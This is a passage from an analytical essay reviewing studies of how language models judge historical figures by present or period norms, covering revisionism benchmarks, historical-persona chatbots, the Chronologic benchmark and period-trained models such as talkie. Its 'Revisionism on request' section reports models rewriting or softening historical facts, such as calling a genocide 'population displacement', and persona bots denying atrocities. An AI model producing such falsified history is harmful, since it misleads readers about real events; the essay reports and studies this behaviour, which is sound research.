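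The same model has leaned the other way on other subjects. In *ChatGPT's interpretation of contested memoryscapes*, González Cantera and Bonacchi asked it in Spanish and English about three memorial sites linked to dictatorships in Spain, Argentina and Chile. They found that it preferred government-aligned and capitalist perspectives, often with far-right rhetoric, particularly in Spanish. The study covered only three sites, and discourse analysis leaves more to the reader's interpretation than a five-point scale does. But tests limited to American labour history in English would have given no reason to expect these results.

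In *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, Celli and Spathulas (2025) found that models agreed with one another about short historical texts more than human annotators did. The people disagreed because of their personal biases, while the models disagreed when they skipped information or made it up. The greater agreement among models seems to contradict the findings above, but it may have arisen because interpreting a supplied text is a narrower task than describing Churchill from memory. It also doesn't show that the models were accurate, since models that had all learned the same present norm would agree about the planter too.

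### Revisionism on request

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep to the facts about events that governments or political movements have tried to rewrite. Its benchmark, HistoricalMisinfo, has 500 events from 45 countries and regions in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, each with a mainstream account and a revisionist one. The researchers asked the models to describe each event in eleven formats, including a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the mainstream account.

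With neutral requests, failure rates on this test ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. The researchers then asked for the revisionist version, for example in a post defending a country against "false accusations", and the five models' failure rates rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%.

The exact figures depend on the judge. One failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failed 28%. But all three judges found a steep rise for every model, and their majority vote matched that of five human raters on 86% of a small sample, so the rise seems real. The models were all small or medium-sized, and larger ones might resist more.

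The rise is harder to interpret, because a defence of a government written on request doesn't show how the model would judge that government otherwise. Ortu and colleagues call the result a robustness failure, which it surely is when the output is a false post that readers will take as true. I think it supports a more modest conclusion about the choice of norms. If models will change even the facts of an event to suit a request, I would expect them to change the norms they apply too when a user asks for a tribute to the planter.

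Revisionism is different from describing the norms of a period. Denying that a real massacre happened is false in any era. But many Virginia planters did think slavery was acceptable, and a model that says so is reporting history accurately. Revisionist accounts can also be recent, since a government may invent one to suit its current politics. A company that trained its models to resist revisionism would have to avoid also making them reluctant to describe what planters thought.

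The neutral answers may matter more for measurement. Very few of the failures endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often the models softened or left out the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" (Ortu et al.). Museum labels, commemorative speeches and social media posts had some of the highest failure rates, while fact checks and textbook passages had some of the lowest. A model that credits the planter on a museum label with running a large and prosperous estate could have weighed the norms of 1780, or could equally have picked up how museum labels sound. The label would be scored as lenient in either case, so tests of historical verdicts should keep to one format or compare several.

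A model's account of an event can also change with the point of view it is asked to take. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) had GPT-4o describe 197 events, once as someone directly affected and once as someone less involved. One event was the Illinois governor's 2003 decision to commute 167 death sentences. As a victim's relative, the model wrote that it felt as if "justice was erased", but as a campaigner for criminal justice reform, it called the decision "a historic act of moral courage".

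Most pairs were less opposed than this. Lamia and colleagues used another model to estimate the probability that each account contradicted its partner. The average was 0.07 and the maximum was 0.83. Among the ten most contradictory pairs, those about military, political and moral subjects scored highest.

The events in this study are only loosely historical, since the earliest dates from January 2000. People still argue over the norms that divided supporters and opponents of the death penalty in 2003. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4o would apply the norms of another century, but it does show the model giving opposite verdicts on the same act in the same year, depending on who is speaking. Whether a model can judge as a planter would, without caricature, is a question about impersonation.

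### Principles and cases

When asked for a general principle, models seem to prefer a compromise. In *AI Roundtable Debate*, the AI company Opper asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether historical figures should be judged primarily by modern ethical standards. All six settled on "somewhat disagree". In a companion exchange, Opper asked whether they should be judged primarily within the context of their time, and all six chose "somewhat agree".

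This is more an illustration than an experiment. The models received one another's arguments, and Gemini's answer changed from "fully disagree" after Claude's output noted that "primarily" does not mean "exclusively". A different order or a second run might have produced a different result.

The compromise is also less definite than it sounds. Suppose "primarily within the context of their time" means giving period norms more than half the weight. In the invented ratings, the slaveholding planter scores −2 by today's norms and +1 by period norms, while the medieval moneylender scores +1 by today's norms and −2 by period norms. With equal weights, both score −0.5. With any more weight on period norms, the moneylender scores worse than the planter. It is hard to believe that any of the six models would accept that ranking. Kimi K2.5 even wrote that the wrongness of torture and slavery was "knowable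 even in ancient times". None of the six mentioned a case like the moneylender's, where the principle is hardest to accept.

A more charitable reading of the answers is that context affects how much people are to blame, but not whether their acts were wrong. Sonar Pro came close to this distinction when it wrote that ignorance can "partially exculpate". But Opper's question was about judging "figures", which doesn't separate blame from wrongness, and most of the answers didn't separate them either.

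The principle settles little, as two exchanges with Grok 4.1 Fast show. In one, it wrote that Thomas Jefferson's slaveholding "was wrong even in nascent abolitionist stirrings". In the other, it wrote that outright modern condemnation was "simplistic and ahistorical" because Jefferson lived when abolitionism was nascent. The two remarks can be reconciled if the first judges the act and the second judges the man. But Grok used the same fact about the period to support criticism of Jefferson in one exchange and to restrain it in the other, so a user who saw only one would get a different impression of its view depending on which it was.

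In ordinary use, people may not get a verdict. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes, each with two answers. When users asked for a political or historical evaluation, only 6.5% of the answers took a specific position instead of presenting several views. The figure was 16.4% for political or historical issues in China. This fits the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, under which models should generally give context on moral questions without taking a stance.

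A model that did judge people in the context of their time would also need to understand that context correctly. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on how cultural attitudes differ between two periods, and kept only questions on which a model had shown some basic knowledge of the culture. The models got the direction of the larger shifts right but underestimated their size, and naming the year did not consistently help. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models to estimate the spread of answers to survey questions from particular years, such as how justifiable adults in Argentina in 2017 thought homosexuality was. As its title says, the models were accurate across places but unreliable across time. Models also tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others, according to a study described in *Scientists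 tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026).

These studies asked models to describe other people's attitudes, not to give their own verdicts, but a mistake in the description could easily carry over into a verdict. Suppose planters rated slaveholding at +1, and a model that underestimates how far opinion has moved since then estimates that they rated it at 0. If the model judges entirely by its estimate of the planters' norm, it will answer 0, and the formula will give it a weight on the present of (0 − 1) / (−2 − 1), or about 0.33. The researcher would conclude that the model partly judges by today's standards, when its only mistake was about what planters thought in 1780.

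## Can a prompted model set present norms aside and speak for a past era?

In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda released Historical Figures Chat, an app that let people talk to simulations of more than 20,000 notable people. It ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When a user asked the simulated Jefferson Davis, president of the slaveholding Confederacy, whether he supported slavery, the simulation said no and added, "I believe that all individuals should be free." Futurism, which reported the exchange, also quoted the app's Andrew Jackson. Jackson owned almost a hundred people at the height of his presidency, but the simulation claimed to have treated everyone fairly "regardless of their race" and to have helped Native Americans assimilate "while still preserving their autonomy".

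The Davis answer is a clear case of moral anachronism because it attributes his enemies' norm to him. The Jackson answer is a little harder to classify, since politicians in any century say they were fair. It is anachronistic because he praises himself by the standard of racial equality and respect for Native autonomy.

Other figures in the app apologised or made excuses. In The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*, the simulated Heinrich Himmler regrets that his actions "went much further than I intended", and Henry Ford blames his reputation as an antisemite on "a few isolated incidents". Makhortykh (2024) notes in *AI and the Holocaust*, a paper for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, that the app falsely presented Joseph Goebbels as having tried to prevent violence against Jews. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Himmler bot also denied involvement in the Holocaust,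 which is hard to reconcile with regretting it. Zane Cooper, a researcher and former history teacher, told The Washington Post that it was as if all these ghosts had "hired the same PR consultants". Both the apologies and the denials are addressed to a listener who already condemns the act.

These are anecdotes about an old model. Users shared the replies they found most absurd, and nobody seems to have counted how many replies were like this. The anecdotes show that a prompted model can attribute present norms to a speaker from the past, but not how often this happens or whether better models still do it.

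### GPT-4o in 1914

Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens ran a more careful test in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then dated the results with a separate model they had trained to guess when a text was published. Its guesses peaked in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty samples of period prose instead of one didn't help.

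Old opinions can be written in a modern style, so the researchers also picked 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently. Some were matters of fact, such as beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Others involved attitudes, such as descriptions of non-European places that turned into generalisations about race. The researchers wrote a question to fit each passage and collected answers from GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and versions of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned (trained further) on about 200 of the passages.

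Three experts with doctorates who had studied the period judged whether the answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. But they disagreed roughly a fifth of the time, and all of them found the work difficult. They faced questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" An answer could be too enlightened or too bigoted for 1914, and the experts could not say exactly where the plausible range began and ended.

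In an easier follow-up task, a new group of experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and picked the one that came from a period source. They chose the authentic passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Random guessing would have given each 25%, so GPT-4o rarely fooled the experts, while the fine-tuned model did so fairly often. The prompted models also tended to step out of the role. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers contained a disclaimer like "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

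### What a prompt leaves in place

A prompt doesn't remove anything from a model's weights, so the model can still draw on later knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested how well models could hide that knowledge when told to answer as if it stopped at an earlier date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about a later fact, but 19.2% of the time when a later event only affected the right answer indirectly. For example, a model that is supposed to know nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using knowledge of the pandemic, even though the question never mentions the pandemic. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time.

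Later prompting methods reduce this leakage, but *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) warns that its own method "cannot guarantee true forgetting". Yakura and colleagues also consider a period persona an unreliable way to keep out later knowledge, which is one reason they used a model trained on text from the period.

All of this concerns facts. Norms are probably more like the Olympics question than like a direct one. A user is unlikely to ask a simulated planter of 1780 when slavery will end, but the model's knowledge that it did end, and that people now despise its defenders, could easily make the planter sound more defensive than a man whose neighbours agreed with him.

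It is also unclear whether a model in a role adopts the beliefs it states. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five invented types from past eras. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true or false. When prompted, the model readily took on the character, but its internal representation of what was true hardly changed. Falsehoods that the character would have believed still scored somewhat higher on the probe than ones he would have rejected.

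Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers for each persona made little difference. The era's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned model stood by those beliefs 14% of the time, and it often retracted them while staying in character. A more intensive kind of character training raised that rate to 62%.

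An actor can play Jefferson Davis without agreeing with him, so a model's disbelief is less of a problem than its quick retractions. A simulated planter who gives up slavery after one mild objection is a poor guide to how planters thought, and a user who argues with him may end up hearing present-day opinions in period language. Sturgeon and colleagues tested only factual beliefs, such as the theory that an invisible aether carries light, so their results don't show whether moral beliefs give way as easily.

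### Chronologic's scores

Underwood and a larger team published *Chronologic* in September 2026. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask a model to fill in a missing phrase or sentence, and others ask it to supply facts or solve problems from old textbooks. In 62 of the 866 questions, the model should recognise that nobody could have known the answer yet. One asks what a radio handbook of 1924 would say about the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s. The hardest questions ask for new writing, such as a paragraph that might have appeared in a particular magazine or a line for a character in a novel.

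On 520 of the simpler questions, an answer passes if a judge model finds it at least as good as the authentic one. The other 346 need a finer scale, so the judge makes pairwise comparisons of the model's answer with authentic answers and with three to seven distractors, which are flawed answers from other books, people or language models. The results place the answer on a scale similar to Elo ratings, which Underwood and colleagues set so that authentic answers average 90.

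One question is about an American army engineer writing in 1861 on whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". This is sensible, but it assumes that rifled guns would eventually replace smooth-bore ones, which was still in doubt in 1861. The answer scored about 16 out of 100, probably because that short phrase reveals hindsight.

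The table gives scores for models that wrote their own answers. The last two columns measure style. Date fidelity is how closely the writing's apparent date matches the requested date, and human authenticity is how well the writing passes for human work of the period.

| Model | New writing | Filling gaps | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 93.0 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
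| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, contexts shuffled | 54.3 | 83.7 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 85.7 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.9 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 38.9 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
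| Talkie 1930, conversational | 32.9 | 6.3 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| Talkie 1930, base | 12.6 | 1.5 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.2 | 19.1 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.2 | 7.3 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

GPT-4o ranks near the bottom for new writing, so its failures in the 1914 experiments are weak evidence about current models. The best score rose from 26 to almost 72 in two years. Talkie, a model trained on period text, does poorly at new writing but leads when researchers measure the probability it assigns to authentic passages.

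It is hard to say how much the remaining gap matters to readers. Underwood and colleagues had six people choose between pairs of answers, and estimated that a model scoring ten points higher than another wins about 55% of the time. If the same rule applied to authentic text, readers would prefer it to GPT-5.6's writing about 59% of the time. This is an extrapolation, and the readers agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, but it suggests that a casual user would often miss the difference.

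The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 shows that a model can match a period's style without matching its substance. It has almost perfect date fidelity and by far the best authenticity score, yet on new writing it trails every recent model, and fine-tuning made it worse at filling gaps and at knowledge questions. Underwood and colleagues advise giving the authenticity score little weight because fine-tuning raises it easily. Users could likewise mistake a simulated planter's 1780 style for evidence that its answers reflect a planter's opinions.

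Shuffling the descriptions of the intended speakers hurt GPT-5.4 most in new writing, but it still scored 54.3 there with the wrong descriptions, higher than GPT-4.1 with the right ones. Much of a good score must therefore come from the question and from general knowledge of the period. Testing whether a model can tell a planter from a Quaker would require questions on which the two disagreed.

### Caricature

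Underwood and colleagues noticed that the strongest models' answers tended to "overplay and caricature" whatever in historical prose departs from present norms. For example, women in nineteenth-century novels could become exaggeratedly pious. The 2023 app had the opposite fault, because its Jackson was too much like a person of today. Both faults may arise because the model starts from the present and then moves too far from it or not far enough.

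The researchers based this finding on reading the answers and give no count, so nobody knows how common caricature is. It is also difficult to detect in a single reply, because plenty of nineteenth-century novels contain a very pious woman. It becomes visible when nearly every woman the model writes is very pious.

Patrick Henry's explanation for keeping people enslaved was simply "inconvenience". A model that treats slaveholders as monsters has difficulty imitating that calmness. It might instead produce a caricatured planter who praises slavery at every opportunity and speaks of the people he holds with constant contempt, though some planters may have talked that way.

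Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Too Good to be Bad*. They had leading models play 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, and used other models to rate how faithful each performance was. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). The models often played subtly malicious characters as superficially aggressive. Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, because the models did worst with traits that it discourages, such as deceit and manipulation.

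If a model regards a slaveholder as a villain, the same training could lead it to wrongly portray him as apologetic, like the app's Himmler, or as a ranting brute. This is only a guess, because Yi and colleagues used fictional characters whose own stories present them as wicked. A planter in 1780 could be well liked, honest in business and untroubled about slavery. Portraying him accurately means making a terrible practice sound ordinary, which the study did not test.

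Models seem better at spotting these faults than at avoiding them, since the reasoning models in *Chronologic* usually preferred the authentic answer to their own weak one. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 examined four sentences about sleeves, two of them from an 1871 American ladies' magazine, and correctly picked out the one that a language model had written. It pointed out that the sentence named no fabric and described a sleeve that blended the fashions of two decades.

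Underwood and colleagues suspect that the first plausible historical chatbots will come from more self-criticism of this kind rather than from keeping models ignorant of later events. That may be right, but the models in these trials had access to authentic text. A model drafting a planter's speech has nothing to compare it with unless someone supplies a real planter's letter.

### From period prose to period morals

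These studies of prose measured how well a model's writing fits a period, and none of them asked for a moral verdict. *Chronologic* touches on moral subjects, such as what an American Quaker periodical might have said in the 1860s about the treatment of Native Americans. But its published scores are grouped by type of task and include questions with no moral content, such as a textbook problem about moving part of a lathe, so they don't show how models did on the moral questions.

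The failures probably generalize to moral questions better than the successes do. A model that uses hindsight in an answer about artillery is unlikely to avoid it in one about slavery, where post-training pushes much harder towards the present view. But a model can score high for new writing and still get the morally charged passages wrong. The shuffled contexts do show that a strong model can adjust what it writes to a named speaker. It would need this ability to voice a planter's norms, but it could still exaggerate them.

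Researchers could measure both errors with the formula for the weight on present norms, w = (v − p) / (n − p), taking v from the character's verdict instead of the model's own. A faithful character should have a weight of 0. Suppose again that planters rated slaveholding at +1 and people today rate it at −2. A simulated planter who rates it at 0 is too modern, with a weight of (0 − 1) / (−2 − 1), or about 0.33. One who rates it at +2 is a caricature, with a weight of (2 − 1) / (−2 − 1), or about −0.33.

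A researcher who averaged the two planters' weights would get 0 and report a perfect imitation. One who looked only for modern opinions, as the people mocking the 2023 app did, would catch only the first planter. A company that fixed its chatbot in response to such a test might replace apologetic slaveholders with cartoonish ones. Positive and negative weights therefore need to be reported separately.

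The scale also has to leave room for exaggeration. In the earlier example, medieval churchmen gave lending at interest a −2, the lowest score available, so a simulated churchman could condemn moneylenders more harshly than a real one without scoring any lower. Items with more moderate period norms would work better.

A model can match a group's average opinion and still misrepresent how much its members disagreed. If planters' opinions ranged from Henry's guilt to open enthusiasm, a hundred simulated planters who all rate slaveholding at exactly +1 are too uniform, even if +1 is the correct average. Researchers would need to compare both the average and the spread of the simulated verdicts with those in letters and other sources from the time.

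## Do models trained only on old text judge by old norms?

A current model prompted to play a planter was trained on two centuries of later argument about slavery, and can at best keep it out of its answers. A period-trained model was trained only on text from before a cutoff date, apart from any later text included by mistake, so its verdicts are a useful comparison. If a current model condemns an act that a period-trained model accepts, some difference between the two must be the cause, and later text is the most likely one. If both condemn the act, someone was probably condemning it in print before the cutoff.

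In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a current model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. They say their own models, trained only on text from before set dates, reproduce a period's moral judgements more reliably, but they give no figures.

### What went into talkie

When it came out in April 2026, talkie-1930 was the largest model of this kind. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained its 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the date because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States.

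Some later text got past their filter. An earlier, smaller version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the released model also contains some about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues list misdated documents and modern introductions or footnotes in old books among the possible causes. Modern introductions are a particular worry for moral questions because an editor introducing a Victorian book may well deplore the author's views on race.

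Present norms could also enter through post-training, which teaches a base model to hold conversations rather than only continue text. The example conversations usually used for this are full of present-day assumptions, so Levine and colleagues started with question-and-answer pairs taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. But they then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to practice prompts, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the last round they trained talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

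They admit that this kind of training "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". For example, the smaller version answered in lists after the training, like a web article. They did not measure whether its moral verdicts changed too. Claude was asked to rate how well talkie followed instructions, not whether its opinions were acceptable, but it might still have given repugnant answers lower marks. If so, the conversational talkie would be somewhat closer to present norms than its base model. A researcher could test this by asking both models the same moral questions.

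The year in talkie's name is misleading as well. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who tested the model before its release reports that 100 copies were asked "what year is it?" and the median answer was about 1860. One reply to another question named Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his likely successor. The historian thinks the etiquette manuals pull the conversational version towards the late Victorian period, although the base model contains ample information about the 1920s. Talkie's verdict on divorce, for example, could therefore reflect the opinions of 1860 or of 1925.

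The model talkie is even less suited to represent the moral views of 1780. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) puts the cutoffs of the documented English models between 1875 and 1946. All of those dates fall after American slavery ended, so these models could learn from abolitionist writing and histories of the Civil War. If talkie condemned the Virginia planter, it might be judging him by the norms of 1900, which would also be moral anachronism.

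### Stricter cutoffs and inherited prejudice

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) criticise talkie's leakage and describe their attempt to keep modern influence out of post-training as well. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. To teach it to answer questions, they built nearly every example answer from a passage in an old document, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for a first set of 1,000 answers, which people then checked for knowledge from after 1913. A version of TypewriterLM wrote the questions for a second set of 287,860 answers.

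But a rule about vocabulary doesn't control which passages end up in the training set. A language model also ranked the first set of answers for quality, and it could have marked down a passage that praised flogging. Luo and colleagues tested their model on general benchmarks and on its knowledge of historical events, so it is unclear whether these precautions affect its moral verdicts.

Two smaller projects from autumn 2026 extend the method to other languages. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models of up to 349 million parameters on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Kocur estimates that later text makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the training data, mostly in modern translations of older works. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest model answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. This suggests that little knowledge of later events leaked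 into the model. But it also shows that a period-trained model can fluently answer a different question from the one the researcher meant, which could also happen in tests of moral verdicts.

Kocur also looked for prejudice. Given the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", the 107-million-parameter model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Since that opening is likely to prompt such a reply, Kocur also tried 2,577 openings that named no group. About 12% of the continuations (320) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of them and judged three to be prejudiced, which is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. Using current models as judges didn't help, because when five of them applied the same written criterion to an earlier batch, the highest rate of prejudice they reported was more than six times the lowest.

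Liu's model of Classical Chinese shows how hard it can be to establish a cutoff, because the available collections of old Chinese books carry no publication dates. Liu first dated many books by the earliest dynasty name in their opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting training text mostly stopped at 1644 but contained twentieth-century material. A second attempt used 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. At least four appear to be later, and coverage of events starts to thin around 1820. Liu warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, but did not measure how often.

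### Twelve questions from old polls

The most direct test of a period-trained model's moral verdicts comes from the Time Machine Experiment by Yakura and colleagues. They gave talkie and GPT-5.5 the same twelve items, eight from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey. The items cover married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, hitting children, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, employing an openly homosexual teacher, women in high political office, and police permits for buying guns.

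In 1936, for example, Gallup asked people whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Yakura and colleagues turned this into an unfinished sentence about a wife who takes paid work although her husband's income is enough. The sentence ended at "is", and the model completed it with a one-word verdict followed by a short reason. The researchers ran the model 25 times on each item and chose one answer to represent the side it usually took.

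Small changes in wording affected talkie's output considerably. It always continued one version of the sentence about married women with a verb instead of a verdict. It also took "for a woman to end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth, so the researchers added the word "deliberately".

The answer chosen from talkie on hitting a child who misbehaves was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", although its verdicts on this item were split. The answer chosen on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". That is plainly unfavourable, but "unsuccessful" is a prediction about how such marriages turn out, and a person could make that prediction without thinking the marriages morally wrong.

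The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve items, which is probably strong evidence that they apply different norms to these subjects. But Yakura and colleagues deliberately picked contested subjects, and they warn against treating the items as a sample of moral topics in general. Some of the ten disagreements may also be sharper than an ordinary user would see, because GPT-5.5 had to choose a side.

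### Do talkie's verdicts match the polls?

Talkie's disagreement with GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it reflects the views of its own period, so Yakura and colleagues compared the side it usually took on each of the eight Gallup items with the majority answer in the oldest available poll. Talkie matched the majority on five of the eight items, or five of seven if abortion is excluded because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case.

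That is a weak result, because someone who chose sides by tossing a coin would match at least five of eight polls about 36% of the time, and at least five of seven about 23% of the time. The two models agreed on only two of the twelve items, so GPT-5.5 must have matched between one and five of the eight polls. The published totals therefore don't rule out that a current model's own opinions fit the old polls as well as talkie's did.

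The three mismatches are hard to interpret because Gallup only began polling in 1935 and first asked some of these questions in the 1960s. Opinion may have changed between the text and the poll, particularly if talkie's answers reflect the 1860s more than the 1920s. The people who wrote books may also have disagreed with the people who later answered Gallup, or talkie's answers may not accurately reflect its training text. Yakura and colleagues accept that the comparison does not test the model against opinion from its own era. A better test would look for the same questions in books and newspapers kept out of the training text.

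### What 240 people took from the conversation

Yakura and colleagues mainly wanted to know how such a model affects the people who talk to it. Earlier research had found that people tend to think past societies were more moral than their own, a belief that repeated surveys don't support. The researchers recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much people valued "being kind, honest, nice, and good" today and about 100 years ago. They then chatted with their model and tried to predict its answers to four of the twelve items, with feedback after each attempt. After a second chat, they gave the ratings again.

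Subtracting the rating for 100 years ago from the rating for today gives a score that is negative when someone believes in moral decline:

| Group | Score before | Score after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | −0.80 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 0.08 |

The belief in decline shrank by 0.79 points more in the talkie group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15), where on average it disappeared. Nearly all of the change came from the rating of the past, which fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today hardly changed.

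Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the session with talkie caused the change, but not which feature of the session did. Participants knew they were talking to a historical model, and talkie is smaller and less capable than GPT-5.5 and writes in a different style. The second rating came minutes after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

It is debatable whether the participants learned something true about the past. They had read verdicts about race, sex and punishment, and then rated how much people valued kindness and honesty. Someone who opposed interracial marriage in 1926 could have valued kindness as much as anyone does now and been badly wrong about what kindness required. A participant who rated that generation lower for its views on marriage may have become less nostalgic by judging it by present norms. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of topics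 may have driven part of the effect.

One participant had learned that "morality is relative to the time you live in", while another concluded that the world "has drastically improved". Many questioned talkie about women and racial minorities, and often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general and then denied it to particular groups. This is not necessarily a fault in the model, since John Locke did much the same. But if talkie's answers differed from public opinion on three of the eight Gallup subjects, some participants revised their view of the past because of opinions that most people then may not have held.

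### The people who got into print

The strongest criticism of talkie comes from Polay, Farr and Jack, who argue in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that white, male and elite writers probably dominate the model's training text, so that it speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". Polay and Jack are doctoral students in history, and Farr is a doctoral student in computer science who works on archives. Farr met two of talkie's makers five months before its release and asked what the training text would leave out, but found them only vaguely interested.

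In one example from Polay and colleagues, a user asks whether talkie would let a black professor teach its child. It refuses and adds that "Black and white should be kept separate." Polay and colleagues don't deny that people thought this in 1930, but they object to a chatbot presenting such an answer as representative of 1930, when black professors and their students had views of their own.

Talkie's makers have not published a list of sources, so researchers have to infer what is in its training text. The historian at Res Obscura found some informal support for their inference. When 70 copies of talkie gave a profession, age and place of residence, the people they described were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman.

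Both sides accept much of the criticism. Yakura and colleagues write that surviving text over-represents literate and well-connected people, and that a model like talkie extends "what was written and preserved" and does not represent what people in 1930 believed. Levine and colleagues want to add other languages partly to include more perspectives. But their announcement warns users only that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and may offend. The critics are right that this isn't enough, because someone who asks the chatbot a question for fun will not read the limitations section of a research paper.

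They are less convincing when they attribute the belief that women are intellectually inferior to men largely to the white elite. They offer no evidence that everyone else rejected it, and people who never published can share a prejudice with those who did. Reformers also wrote books, so on some subjects talkie could be more liberal than the public of the period.

The two sides also disagree about what to do with bigoted answers. Polay and colleagues point out that developers routinely use post-training to stop models from producing them, and they fault talkie's team for declining to. Such training would defeat a researcher's purpose, because it would teach the model present norms. Kocur takes a middle position, arguing that suppressing the Polish model's prejudices would make it less useful to historians, but that nobody should offer it to the public as a chatbot without a filter and a visible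 explanation. Talkie's website now has a second model that hides answers it flags as "potentially inappropriate" behind a button marked "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is incomplete and at best a narrow perspective on the past. That seems better, because users would learn what is wrong with the answer and the model's verdicts would stay unchanged.

Adding more diverse training text would help only if users could then get the model to draw on it. Underwood and colleagues caution that a model trained on the past may still struggle to write from any specific point of view, and in their test talkie did poorly when it had to write as specified kinds of speaker. A user who wants to know what a black schoolteacher thought in 1925 needs a model that was trained on such teachers' writing and can distinguish their views from those of a London physician.

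### What a verdict from talkie is evidence of

When talkie finishes a sentence with disapproval of interracial marriage, this is evidence that disapproval is a likely ending given the mix of pre-1931 English print that libraries kept and scanned. The output suggests which arguments writers used, and a historian can then look for real examples. It is not evidence of what most people thought in 1930, still less of how they behaved.

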